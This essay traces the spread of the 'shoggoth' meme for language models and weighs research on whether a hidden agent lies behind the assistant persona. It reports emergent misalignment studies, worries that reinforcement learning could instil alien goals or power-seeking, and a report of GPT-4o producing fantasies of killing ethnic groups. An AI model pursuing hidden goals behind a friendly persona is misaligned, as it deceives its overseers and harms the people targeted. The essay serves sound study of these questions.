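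A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *the persona selection model* objected that the theory could have explained the opposite result just as easily. Most people who write insecure code are badly taught and mean no harm, so a model trained to write it might well have stayed friendly. A co-author replied that the training examples looked deliberate, and pointed to a clearer case in which a model trained to use old-fashioned names for birds began to answer other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, for example by giving the number of US states as 38. The theory could not as easily have explained the opposite result there. But the commenter had a point, because successful predictions would be much more persuasive than explanations of known results.

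### When nobody is talking to the Assistant

If a model has an agenda behind its role, some sign of it might appear when there is no role to play. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the formatting that marks a conversation. The model treated the words as part of a computer file and, instead of writing a poem, continued with the technical settings that would normally come next, as a base model might have done. The researchers count this against strong versions of the shoggoth view, because post-trained models usually show no more sign of coherent goals outside conversations than base models do.

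They also found an exception. They wrote a message in which a user tells Claude Sonnet 4.5 that a coin flip will decide its task. The model must calculate the odds of rolling a seven with two dice if the coin lands heads, or write a program to help poison a city's water supply if it lands tails. The message breaks off just before the user announces the result, and the model has to continue it.

The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The researchers repeated the test in 50 versions, pairing each of five tasks that Claude tends to prefer with each of five that it tends to avoid, then swapping the sides of the coin. The post-trained model consistently favoured the outcome that led to the preferred task. The base model it was trained from usually gave each side a probability of about 50%.

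These were the user's words, and post-training mainly teaches a model to produce the Assistant's. If RLHF and the other late stages only added a mask, they should not have changed the results for the user's coin. The result fits poorly with the drawing, in which the body looks the same before and after, and with the strictest form of the operating-system view, in which a post-trained model still only predicts text.

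Marks and colleagues think their observations do little to decide between the views, since each can accommodate the result with some adjustment. Someone who believes in the shoggoth could argue that the model itself has adopted the Assistant's preferences. On the operating-system view, the Assistant's traits may have carried over into other people's text. Their conclusion is fair, but the preference was for a dice puzzle over mass poisoning, so if it came from the shoggoth, the shoggoth's preference matched the Assistant's.

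### Could more training create a shoggoth?

The evidence from inside the models may be biased. Marks and colleagues warn of a streetlight effect, in which people search where it is easiest to look. Features that a model carries over from human text may be easier to recognise than those it develops later, so researchers would find too many of them. Some new features do appear in post-training, although one study put them at under 1% of the total. Many of these relate to typical chatbot behaviour, such as refusing requests.

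The other concern is that reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour with no human character to copy. Programs have used it to learn superhuman chess and Go from scratch. Language models start with a large stock of personas, and training can probably adapt one of these more easily than it can build a new kind of agent. Evolution similarly adapted the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers. But the advantage of adapting a persona may shrink as companies train models for longer, or on tasks that no human character would perform.

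Researchers don't agree on how much post-training can teach from scratch. Guo and colleagues found that models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their pre-training data. But Donoway and colleagues found that small models seemed to acquire a real ability to solve hard chess puzzles. Marks and colleagues did not notice the persona account becoming less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they call this an intuition.

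*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, a LessWrong essay, is more pessimistic. It argues that pre-training data contains no real superintelligence for a model to imitate, so a model that becomes one through reinforcement learning will have to extrapolate, and may end up with values that people wouldn't endorse. Reinforcement learning also strengthens some skills that have little to do with character. A reasoning model may generate an answer, write "wait", try again and choose the best attempt. A persona can influence which answers the model considers and picks, but the search is a separate skill. One commenter replied that the traits a company reinforces along the way would probably persist as the model became more capable.

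If a language model does develop alien goals, heavy reinforcement learning is a likelier source than pre-training. This reverses the drawing, in which pre-training makes the monster and the later stages make it presentable. The evidence that post-training changes little counts against a hidden agent. It might also be hard to notice a model developing alien goals. In the LessWrong discussion, a co-author of *The Persona Selection Model* conceded that a persona or a shoggoth could equally well explain behaviour such as seeking power.

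### What "alien" means

Some critics think the shoggoth was always a poor metaphor. Milička (2024), in *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models*, argues that it dehumanises these systems when we should stop comparing them with humans at all. Calling a model a monster still places it at the bottom of a human scale, and that scale doesn't apply to it because a model can't be cold-hearted any more than a single atom can be hot.

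This is a good objection to the way many people use the picture, since a menacing creature leads people to ask what it wants. It is less fair to the original sketch, which separated the monster from the mask much as Milička recommends separating the model from the character. He also claims, without offering data, that most people who use the metaphor feel threatened by AI. The soft toys and the jokes mocking "doomers" suggest a more mixed group.

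The word "alien" is itself a problem because people use it to mean different things. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several meanings. An AI system can be alien because its abilities differ from human ones, so that it is brilliant at some tasks and poor at others. It can have alien goals, as in the masked-shoggoth view. It can produce ideas that people were unlikely to think of but can understand once they hear them. The paper focuses on a stranger possibility, that a model uses distinctions for which humans have no adequate concept.

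They argue that such distinctions are possible in principle, because a model's internal states could have more properties than any finite description can pick out. We don't yet know whether real models use any of them. Researchers usually start from a human idea such as deception or refusal and look for it inside the model, which is a poor way to discover an idea that humans don't have. Pierucci and colleagues propose first finding a pattern that reliably affects what the model does, then measuring its effects, and only then asking whether anyone can put it into words.

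A concept that nobody can put into words would come close to what @TetraspaceWest told Roose the creature stood for.

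## How did the framing spread after the article?

Within a month of Roose's article, CNBC, The Economist and Newsweek had published pieces on the shoggoth. Writers kept the monster but often changed what it stood for, and several left out the creator's caution that it was not necessarily evil or sentient. By late 2025, a party for AI researchers had shoggoth stickers, and a course on post-training covered the meme's history. These later examples are weak evidence of how many insiders shared the meme before the article, because some of them may have learned it from Roose.

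### A Lovecraft scholar and a theory about rationalists

On 12 June 2023 CNBC published Mike Calia's interview with S. T. Joshi, a leading Lovecraft scholar. The headline, as O'Toole recorded it, called the shoggoth "a monstrous viral meme in the A.I. world", the same loose label that Roose had used. Joshi is not an authority on who was posting the meme, so the interview is not good evidence of whether AI insiders shared it.

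Nine days later The Economist published the essay by Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, a statistician. They repeated Roose's story about "glimpsing the shoggoth" but had their own explanation for the meme. They wrote that it went viral because an influential community of Silicon Valley rationalists feared a "Singularity", in which an inhuman artificial intelligence would displace or even destroy humanity.

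That is a much smaller group than the "tech people" whose anxieties Roose described. The claim fits the meme's first weeks, when several of the people who spread the meme were close to LessWrong, but it is less convincing for the much larger audience that Musk's version reached.

Farrell posted a longer version of the essay on 3 July. It gave no evidence about why people had shared the picture, left out @TetraspaceWest and the caution about evil and sentience, and described the shoggoths as slaves that had revolted.

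### Markets and bureaucracies as older shoggoths

Farrell and Shalizi agreed that language models are shoggoths but denied that the models will rise up against us. Shalizi had argued in 2012 that the real Singularity began about two centuries ago with the Industrial Revolution, when markets and bureaucracies grew into vast systems for processing information. In their essay, they describe language models as a new and still fairly small system of the same kind.

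Prices are the easiest example. A company that makes car batteries needs to know what lithium costs, not how it is mined, and a carmaker only needs to know what the battery company charges. Each price condenses knowledge about mines and factories that no single person could hold. Farrell took this idea from the economist Friedrich Hayek. He took a similar one from the social scientist James Scott, who described how bureaucracies reduce complicated lives to general categories so that a state can tax and organise people. Opinion polls simplify what the public wants in much the same way.

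Large societies can't work without such systems, but the systems can seem monstrous to the people subject to them. Someone who loses a job because prices changed on another continent is harmed by a system that nobody planned or fully understands, even though it consists entirely of people's actions.

Language models condense written text in a similar way. In *On Shoggothim* (2023), a post on his blog Three-Toed Sloth, Shalizi compared them to library catalogues rather than to individual minds. He noted that markets and states go further, because they run on people as well as on what people produce.

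Farrell still called the result incomprehensible, but wrote that behind the shoggoth "lurks what we have said and written". His view is hard to reconcile with the creator's statement to Roose that the creature thinks in a way totally different from humans. It is closer to the tweet that prompted the drawing, in which @lovetheusers called GPT-3 a mirror.

It also leads to different worries. Farrell wondered whether a language model could preserve some of the local knowledge that prices leave out, or help an official weigh the details of a case instead of forcing it into a category. But a model could make decisions more arbitrary. A citizen can, at least in principle, follow the paper trail of an ordinary bureaucratic decision, but it is much harder to trace a model's answer back through its training data and all the changes the company made to the model afterwards.

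Some readers of Language Log weren't persuaded. One pointed out that religions might also count as shoggoths and are far older than the Industrial Revolution. Another, Seth, made the more serious objection that people who fear AI imagine something that could outlast humanity, whereas a market would vanish with the people in it. Jonathan Smith replied that the metaphor was entirely about this fear and dismissed it as nonsense. That is a fair reading of the essay, but it doesn't answer Seth's objection, because a model's origin in human text doesn't settle what it could do once it exists.

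Farrell and Shalizi (2026) were still making the argument in *AI as Social Technology*, which criticises writers who expect artificial general intelligence to dissolve existing institutions. The economist Brad DeLong (2025) repeated the older essay's idea in *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies*, giving the US military's use of body counts in Vietnam as an example of what happens when a system reduces people to cogs. He presented the shoggoth as Farrell and Shalizi's metaphor, so readers who first met it there would have no reason to think of Roose or Twitter.

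### A horse's head and an octopus

The science fiction writer Bruce Sterling treated the shoggoth as AI "folklore" in an essay about the AI craze, published in Newsweek on 28 June 2023. The forum post *Bruce Sterling on the AI mania of 2023* recounts that he grouped it with two other myths: Roko's basilisk, an imagined future AI that punishes people who didn't help to create it, and the paperclip maximiser, which would destroy the world to make more paper clips. Both came out of debates about the dangers of advanced AI, so the grouping fits Farrell and Shalizi's account of the meme better than it fits the view that the meme was a joke among engineers.

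In *Folk stories are never facts* (2023), users of the community site MetaFilter discussed a long extract from Sterling. He agreed that even programmers can't understand the unmasked monster, but he gave the mask a new meaning, the public interface of web page and prompt. He argued that companies couldn't make sense of a raw neural network, so the money was in making a cute mask for it. He compared this to mounting a wooden horse's head on the front of an early car to reassure people.

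It's a good joke about marketing, but it drops the technical claim in the original drawing. If the mask is only a web page, readers have no reason to ask what RLHF changes inside the model. A MetaFilter user called Artw objected instead that the essay's levity obscured the harm AI companies were already doing, and said researchers had lost their jobs for drawing attention to that harm.

The historian Antoinette Burton (2024) moved even further from the drawing. In *The Octopus Is Back*, she called the creature "Shoggy" and wrote that it played on inside jokes about how language models work. She didn't explain the jokes or mention RLHF or the mask. Her subject was the octopus as an image of empire. In the nineteenth century, the satirist Fred W. Rose drew war maps that showed military powers as octopuses. An 1880s cartoon gave the octopus the head of John Bull, the personification of England,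 and showed each leg gripping a colony such as India or Jamaica.

Burton argued that people in technology had adopted this emblem without knowing its history, and that AI carries on the racial biases of empire. One of her examples was a study of radiology software that referred fewer Black patients than white patients with similar signs of disease. That evidence matters regardless of the mascot's appearance, but the link to the shoggoth is weaker because Lovecraft's creatures were not octopuses.

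### How the qualifications disappeared

Burton's term "insiders" is about as vague as Roose's "A.I. world". Wikipedia's article on shoggoths is more specific, stating that AI researchers and engineers adopted the monster as a meme in 2023 and citing Roose and CNBC. In the passage that O'Toole reproduced, Roose dated the meme's arrival to December 2022 and didn't specify researchers or engineers. Wikipedia's wording suggests laboratory staff, who are a small minority of the known early sharers.

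The same article attributes the phrase "glimpsing the shoggoth" to members of the AI community in general, while independent accounts of Roose's report attribute it to one friend. The article also describes the intelligence as "unknowable", though the creator suggested only that the creature's nature *might* be unknowable, and it omits the caution about evil and sentience. Together, these small changes make the meme's popularity and message seem better established than they were.

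In June 2025, Bownds (2025), in *The Monster Inside ChatGPT*, reposted a Wall Street Journal opinion piece by Cameron Berg and Judd Rosenblatt of the company AE Studio. They reported that twenty minutes and $10 of credits were enough to expose disturbing tendencies in GPT-4o. Its outputs included fantasies about America's downfall and the idea of killing ethnic groups. They wrote that such results had led some AI researchers to call language models shoggoths.

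This gets the order of events wrong, unless they were thinking of earlier incidents such as Roose's conversation with Sydney. The drawing appeared more than a year before OpenAI released GPT-4o. The behaviour also resembles emergent misalignment, and in such cases researchers found something inside GPT-4o that was closer to a human villain than to an alien.

Berg and Rosenblatt attributed the nickname to "some" researchers, who used it for language models in general. A day after their piece appeared, a blogger retold it in Views by the Bay's *The Monster That's About to be Unleashed* (2025), but attributed the nickname to "the field of AI" and applied it to out-of-control AI.

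### The monster takes on new meanings

Later writers used the shoggoth for whatever they found strange about AI. In a January blog post, the software developer Willison (2025) quoted an explanation by the data scientist Colin Fraser. Fraser wrote that the chatbot Claude is a character in a story and that the shoggoth is the language model that writes Claude's lines. In his account, the user writes the other character's lines, so the user and the model write every conversation together as fiction.

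Fraser wrote that all the Shoggoth wants is to produce text that is statistically likely to please "The Raters", though he doubted that "motivations" was the right word. His Shoggoth therefore differs slightly from the one in the drawing, because human feedback has shaped the creature itself as well as its mask.

In October 2025, *The American Scholar* published "Baby Shoggoth Is Listening", Dan Kagan-Kans's essay about people who write for AI models instead of human readers. Kagan-Kans quoted Gwern, the essayist who had argued on LessWrong about what lies under the mask. Gwern's idea is that future models will learn from what people publish now, so anyone who writes online is "voting on the future of the shoggoth". In the essay, the full-grown shoggoth is a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet, and Kagan-Kans didn't mention a mask or RLHF.

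A blogger who writes about old pulp magazines then came across the term in his article. The blogger's post, Tellers of Weird Tales' *Shoggoths with Smiley Faces* (2025), restored the smiley face and complained that some people seemed to look forward to the AI shoggoth's arrival. It said they had evidently never seen the February 1936 cover of *Astounding Stories*, because people are supposed to run away from shoggoths.

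The image was still in use in late 2026. In *Have we unleashed a cosmic horror with AI?*, Caddy (2026) linked to Roose's article and wrote that "people in AI circles" had used the metaphor for a while, which is close to Roose's wording. Caddy focused mainly on how AI makes people feel, and acknowledged that AI differs from Lovecraft's horrors because people made it and can partly understand it. Some people think Frankenstein's monster is a better comparison for that reason.

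Accidental Intelligence's *Apocalypse Mascots* is a joke add-on for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It puts a monster called Yoggy above the user's prompt. Yoggy grows eyes when the agent reads files and hands when the agent edits them. While working, Yoggy also holds up a smiley that, according to the product page, "the doomers drew on it in 2022". Yoggy's body represents how much access the user has given the agent rather than pre-training.

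### What insiders' later use can prove

The best evidence that people who build language models use the meme comes from Lambert, who has worked on post-training. The course page on shoggoths is subtitled "Post-training necessary lore" and shows shoggoth stickers from a party that his newsletter, Interconnects, held at the NeurIPS conference in December 2025. Researchers at Anthropic now also use "masked shoggoth" as the name of a hypothesis.

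Lambert thinks the meme is in many ways stronger than ever, but is now less about RLHF than about how little anyone understands these models. Lambert gives the recent growth in reinforcement learning as one reason, so he now sees a training stage that the drawing showed as part of the disguise as a source of the models' strangeness.

Stickers from 2025 are weak evidence about early 2023, however. They are what we would expect if the meme was already an emblem of AI insiders before Roose wrote about it. But we would also expect them if many insiders had first read about it in The New York Times. Suppose someone considers these two histories equally likely, and puts the chance of seeing such stickers at 60% under the first and 50% under the second. Seeing them should raise the probability of the first history from 50% to only about 55%. (The numbers are invented, but any similar pair would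 give a similar result.)

Lambert's references don't settle the matter either. The page lists only two, Lovecraft's novella and Roose's article. But Lambert co-wrote a 2022 guide to RLHF, which Goujon and Ricci cite, so Lambert may well have seen the drawing when it was new and cited Roose because a newspaper is a convenient source. Students who learn the meme from the course, however, get it with a citation to Roose's article.

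Wording is sometimes a better clue to Roose's influence. "Glimpsing the shoggoth" was a private remark to Roose, so its use in The Economist and on Wikipedia traces back to him. Burton's essay doesn't name Roose, but it describes an octopus-like creature with a "blobby shape" and "black goo". Roose's article described "bloblike" monsters made of "iridescent black goo", under a headline about an octopus-like creature. So many matches are probably not a coincidence. Kagan-Kans also used the word "bloblike", but one ordinary word is weak evidence, especially since the person he quoted was Gwern.

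Much of the framing was already spreading before Roose's article. Know Your Meme dates the meme's rise on Twitter and LessWrong to late 2022 and early 2023, and the article only briefly interrupted the later decline in posts. Farrell matched the human face to supervised fine-tuning and the smiley to reinforcement learning, repeating labels that @anthrupad had put on the drawing in February. Roose's clearest contributions were the friend's phrase, the interview with the creator and a well-known article for others to cite.

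Even people close to the meme's origins have learned from Roose's article. In a comment on *The LLM shoggoth meme is weirder than you think*, a member of Lightcone, the team that runs LessWrong, wrote that they say "shoggoth" instead of "LLM", as in "I asked shoggoth". This saves them from naming a particular model and reminds them that they are working with something alien that they don't fundamentally understand or trust. The commenter found the meme's history interesting and thought it was crazy that it had started the way it did. The essay relied on Roose's article for the creator's part in that history.
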